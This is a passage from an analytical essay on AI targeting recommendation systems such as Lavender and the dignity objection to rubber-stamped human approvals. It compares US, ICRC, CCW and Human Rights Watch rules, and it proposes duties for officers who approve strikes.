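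Saxon's argument about autonomous weapons also applies to fast human approvals. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American army corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 people. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the newer group would be responsible for more than 100 times as many. Having a person approve every target would not restore the time to think about each one.

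Douer and Meyer mention the "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails although she had little control over it. An army that has an officer rubber-stamp 300 names a day so that somebody will be answerable is using her as a mere means, which Kant said nobody should do to a person.

However, Saxon's account of the dignity objection is incomplete because it leaves out the man in the farmhouse. If only the officer loses something, the mortar commander has no complaint, and the army could satisfy the officer by giving her more interesting work and letting the software approve the strikes. Saxon would object that killing is too important for people to stop thinking about it, but it is so important mainly because of what it does to the person killed.

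Slowing down gives officers time to consider reasons, but an army also has to give them the evidence and let them act on what they find.

### Pfaff: acting for a person's sake

Pfaff is more optimistic about decision support. He accepts that respect for persons requires anyone who harms another to consider the respect owed to that particular person. He says humans maintain this respect as long as they still make the decision to kill or "act on the output" of a decision support system, although the machine then stands between them and the people affected.

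The standard in the essay's main text is much more lenient than the one in his note. An officer who approves every name acts on the software's output 300 times a day without ever considering a reason not to harm someone. She shows respect by the main text's standard but not by the note's. The note fits the rest of Pfaff's argument better, since he values human judges for their ability to find reasons for mercy that no rule anticipated.

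Pfaff then proposes another way to show respect, which would not require a human decision about each person. He uses the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that people act for a person's sake if they follow a rule that sometimes benefits him and never disadvantages him. Suppose AI makes attacks more precise and reduces killing from rage or fatigue. Pfaff argues that if nobody is at greater risk than before, using the AI shows respect for everyone it might affect, even if the machine makes all the decisions.

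The word "never" is the problem, because a recommendation system can make each attack more accurate and also make many more attacks possible. Suppose analysts choose 100 targets a month and get 10 of them wrong. With the system, the same analysts choose 1,000 and get 50 wrong. The error rate has halved, but the army now kills 40 more people by mistake every month. Some of them, like the plumber, would have been safer without the system because the analysts would never have had time to consider them.

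Pfaff's argument might work if an army used the software to choose its usual 100 targets more carefully. But +972's sources said Lavender filled a far longer list than before. An army that expands its list this way cannot claim to act for the sake of the people it has added, so an officer still needs to consider each of them individually.

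## Where treaties and military rules draw the line

An officer who approves every nomination unread may well be breaking the law of war, which requires anyone who decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is not a civilian. But she is probably not breaking any rule that governments have drafted for autonomous weapons. Most of those rules apply only to weapons that both select and engage targets without further human intervention, so they don't cover software that only nominates the mortar commander as a target.

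### The American directive

The US Department of Defense regulates these weapons through Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, cited in Sari's (2026) working paper on target selection, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 version used the term "human operator", but Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the operator is still human.

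Semi-autonomous weapons are a separate category. They engage only targets an operator has selected, but they may find and track possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, and steer themselves to the one he chooses. A drone that a pilot has locked on to the mortar commander is therefore semi-autonomous. So is a weapon that suggests targets, provided the operator controls the choice. Software like Lavender, which belongs to no particular weapon, may not fit either category.

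The directive, which doesn't appeal to dignity, allows autonomous weapons but requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or field them.

In a statement on lethal autonomous weapons, the United States (2020) said its definitions focus on what it considers the most important issue, that people can rely on these weapons to select and engage targets. It added that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for how they use them. This reasoning also applies to cases outside the definitions, such as an officer who approves a machine's target list unread. She relies on the machine to select targets, even though she relies on a pilot to engage them.

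### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that apply force against people. It gave both ethical and legal reasons for the second ban. In August the ICRC (2026) again asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". It would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a farmhouse that becomes a target only because a mortar commander is sleeping in it.

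This proposal comes closer to the dignity objection than the American directive because it would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people. An autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill the crew, since it would not be targeting them directly. But the ban would protect the mortar commander only from a weapon that selects and attacks him by itself. If the same formula gave him the same score of 83 and an officer approved the attack, the ban would not apply.

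### "Identify, select, and engage"

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members decide by consensus. Its group of governmental experts drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the draft described a system that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks, and delegates argued over whether to add "identify". The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), from that December, uses "identify, select, and engage".

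The draft joins the three functions with "and", so a system must do all three to count, whereas Asaro wavered between "and" and "or". As in Asaro's account, the parts of a weapon need not be in one place, because the draft covers any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology. Lavender, an aircraft and its bomb might therefore form one system if no human intervened between them. An officer's approval counts as human intervention, and the draft does not specify how much thought the approval needs.

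Delegates spent much of the final session, in August and September 2026, on what a human must choose for a weapon to fall outside the description. The text would exclude weapons that attack a "specific group of targets", and some states wanted "group of specific targets" instead. According to an automatic transcript of the debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Bangladesh argued that the existing phrase could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. It wanted a human to determine each one. For example, if an army sent an aircraft after "the mortar crews in this valley", the crews might be a specific group even though nobody had yet picked out any of them.

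The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept his wording, but before the group adopted it, he put an interpretation on record. According to the UN transcript, the phrase means targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If they define only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The aircraft over the valley would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, but a weapon that an officer aims at a barracks would not, even if she knows none of the 60 soldiers inside.

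This line closely tracks who selects the target. A drone that has locked onto a target falls outside it because a pilot chose that target, even though software completes the attack. Nothing in the text supports the view that a machine must not carry out the killing.

Ireland worried that the exclusion could let dangerous systems through, because an operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, which would address the face-matching weapon that searches for a man for a year. The chair mentioned neither point in the interpretation.

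It also leaves open what happens when a recommendation system supplies the targets. Suppose software nominates 40 men, an officer approves them all without reviewing them, and the army loads their faces into drones that find and attack them. The army could say that its officer determined the targets, so the drones are not autonomous weapons. A critic could reply that the software determined them and the officer merely agreed. The word "themselves" supports the critic's reading, but the chair gave no test for when approving targets counts as determining them. An army could therefore use a careless approval to take both the software and the drones outside the rules.

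### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's description of autonomous weapons, its requirement of human control and judgement, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also drops the reference to ethical considerations, where a concern for dignity would most naturally have gone, and refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas the draft referred to all international law.

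The requirement of human control does not cover the officer who approves nominations. The ICRC's working paper on the draft (2026) describes the requirement as human judgement and control "with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that its references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not demand constant direct control. Russia said at a preparatory meeting the following week that each state should decide what form human control takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

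The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one.

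Support for negotiations was broad, though the counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September, including 70 members of the treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules in November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The ICRC cited 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October. A General Assembly resolution needs only a majority, whereas the treaty's consensus rule lets a single objecting state block a decision.

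### Where Human Rights Watch puts dignity

Dignity is more prominent in campaigners' proposals. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) treats dignity as a principle underlying all human rights, and argues that autonomous weapons violate it through "their process of making life-and-death determinations". It also says that these machines kill without being able to understand the value of a life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

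The charges about determinations and data points mainly concern how targets are selected. The charge about understanding could apply to either selection or killing, since a machine that bombs a man an analyst chose understands his life no better than one that chose him itself. Human Rights Watch does not separate the two steps because the weapons it describes perform both. In discussing a treaty, it links dignity to weapons that "identify and apply force to people" through target profiles.

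Human Rights Watch proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control. These bans would not cover a system that only recommends targets, even though the objection about reducing people to data points applies equally to it. But Human Rights Watch also proposes a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. This duty would govern conduct rather than a particular kind of system, so that it also covers unforeseen technologies. An army that bombed the mortar commander on a system's nomination that nobody had read could break this duty without owning any autonomous weapons.

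The table applies the four sets of rules to him.

| Rule | Software nominates him, an officer approves, a pilot bombs | A pilot locks a drone on to him, software completes the attack | Software matches him to a profile and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not an autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon, normally subject to senior review |
| ICRC's proposed ban | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
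| UN expert group's text | Does not apply | Does not apply, because a human determined the target | Applies, and requires human control and judgement |
| Human Rights Watch's general duty | Depends on the approval | Depends on the pilot's control, which he probably has | Violation |

### Three options for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), considered in 2025 whether diplomats should deal with decision support software alongside autonomous weapons. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing target lists, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, but decision support can affect several. They point out that the decision to use force can therefore originate before the mission begins. Software may single out the mortar commander while an army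 is compiling its target list, days before anyone launches a weapon.

They give governments three options.

- **Include decision support in the talks on autonomous weapons.** Delegates already know the arguments about human control, and the same people could close the gap between the software and the drones that attack the men it nominates. But the expert group has just spent three years describing weapons that identify, select and engage. Adding software that does not engage anyone would reopen that description, and a state that wanted no agreement at all could use the dispute to delay one.
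- **Start a separate process.** Negotiators could then concentrate on how officers use nominations, without having to decide whether a database is a weapon. They would also start years behind the talks on autonomous weapons, which have yet to produce a treaty.
- **Take no specific approach.** The law of war would still apply to every strike, and states could discuss the software in wider forums on military AI. This would suit a government that sees the software as just another source of intelligence.

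Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of the three options, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional will, but they recommend that states consider whether decision support needs its own process. They compare the technologies on law and the risk of unintended harm but leave ethics aside, so they do not weigh the dignity objection. At least for critics who want a human to decide on each death, that objection counts against the third option, because existing law lets a commander attack enemy fighters without asking whether each attack is warranted.

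### Anthropic's limit and Villar's criticism

Companies that sell AI to armed forces also have to set limits on its use. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, declined to have its language models used for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. On its own, this limit would rule out only the use of a machine that both chooses the target and kills. It would still allow a language model to read the mortar commander's call records and nominate him as a target.

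Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, thinks such a limit may be ethically valuable, but she objects that it seems to treat the mere presence of a human who authorises the attack as the central safeguard. She distinguishes human control, which includes being able to intervene in time, from human judgement, which means assessing whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances. An officer who can reject a proposed target has control but may know too little to exercise judgement.

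So far this agrees with Asaro's warning about the untrained person in front of a screen, but Villar goes further. She argues that when a recommendation system turns data into a proposed target, it strips the information of its context, which prevents the officer from making a meaningful assessment. She has no such objection to software that only presents information and leaves people to work out who is a lawful target.

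This claim does not hold for every nomination. The mortar commander's score leaves out most of what matters about him, but an officer can still open the call records, watch the footage and ask a patrol what it saw. The nomination prevents a proper assessment only if the army withholds this evidence or gives her no time to use it. Villar's criticism is more convincing against a policy that requires a human but does not specify what that human must know.

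Villar also describes the growing use of recommendation systems as an attempt to legitimise controversial targeting to the public. Some governments may have this motive, but an army also has an obvious military reason to want more targets faster, and she offers little evidence about what its planners intended. A company's refusal to supply one kind of weapon doesn't imply that it considers everything else safe. But the refusal doesn't settle what the company's customer must do before acting on a nomination, which Villar thinks matters most.

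### Reasons for a narrower rule

A treaty can sensibly cover less than the moral objection behind it. Negotiators need a description that states can apply consistently, whether or not the property it describes meets Kahn's test. "Selects and engages without human intervention" is much easier to apply than "kills a person whom nobody properly considered". Governments can also accept the first description without agreeing on what dignity means.

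The expert group made its description easier to apply by basing it on what a system can do. According to the chair, the system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. This helps with Baker's problem that outsiders cannot tell which mode a weapon was in, because a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself would fit the description in either mode. Verification would still be difficult, because two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update could quickly change what either can do. The exclusion for targets that humans have determined makes verification harder still, because it depends on what people did before the launch.

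A ban on software that nominates people as targets would be even harder to define and verify. Intelligence analysts have always sorted names, and a program that ranks files by relevance may have much the same effect as one that labels targets. An army could call its nominations "leads" and keep using the same formula. The ban would also stop a careful officer from using software to find evidence she would otherwise miss, which neither Heyns nor Asaro wants.

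These are good reasons to keep recommendation systems out of the definition of an autonomous weapon, but they do not justify leaving approvals unregulated. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons is easy to satisfy. If it forbids an aircraft from automatically attacking everyone who scores 80 or more, the army can comply by having an officer approve every name on the list before the aircraft attacks.

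States could regulate how officers approve strikes instead of regulating the software. A rule might give the officer authority to refuse and require her to see the underlying evidence and record her reasons for attacking this person. It would apply whether a formula or an analyst produced the name, so nobody would need to define a recommendation system. Outsiders would rarely see the records, but the law already regulates a commander's estimate of whether civilian deaths would be excessive, which outsiders also struggle to check. Investigators and courts martial could at least ask for the records after a strike.

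A government could adopt such a rule without waiting for consensus in Geneva. It could support a narrow treaty on autonomous weapons and also write the duties of approving officers into its own targeting manual. The United States has already set its own rules for autonomous weapons through a national directive.
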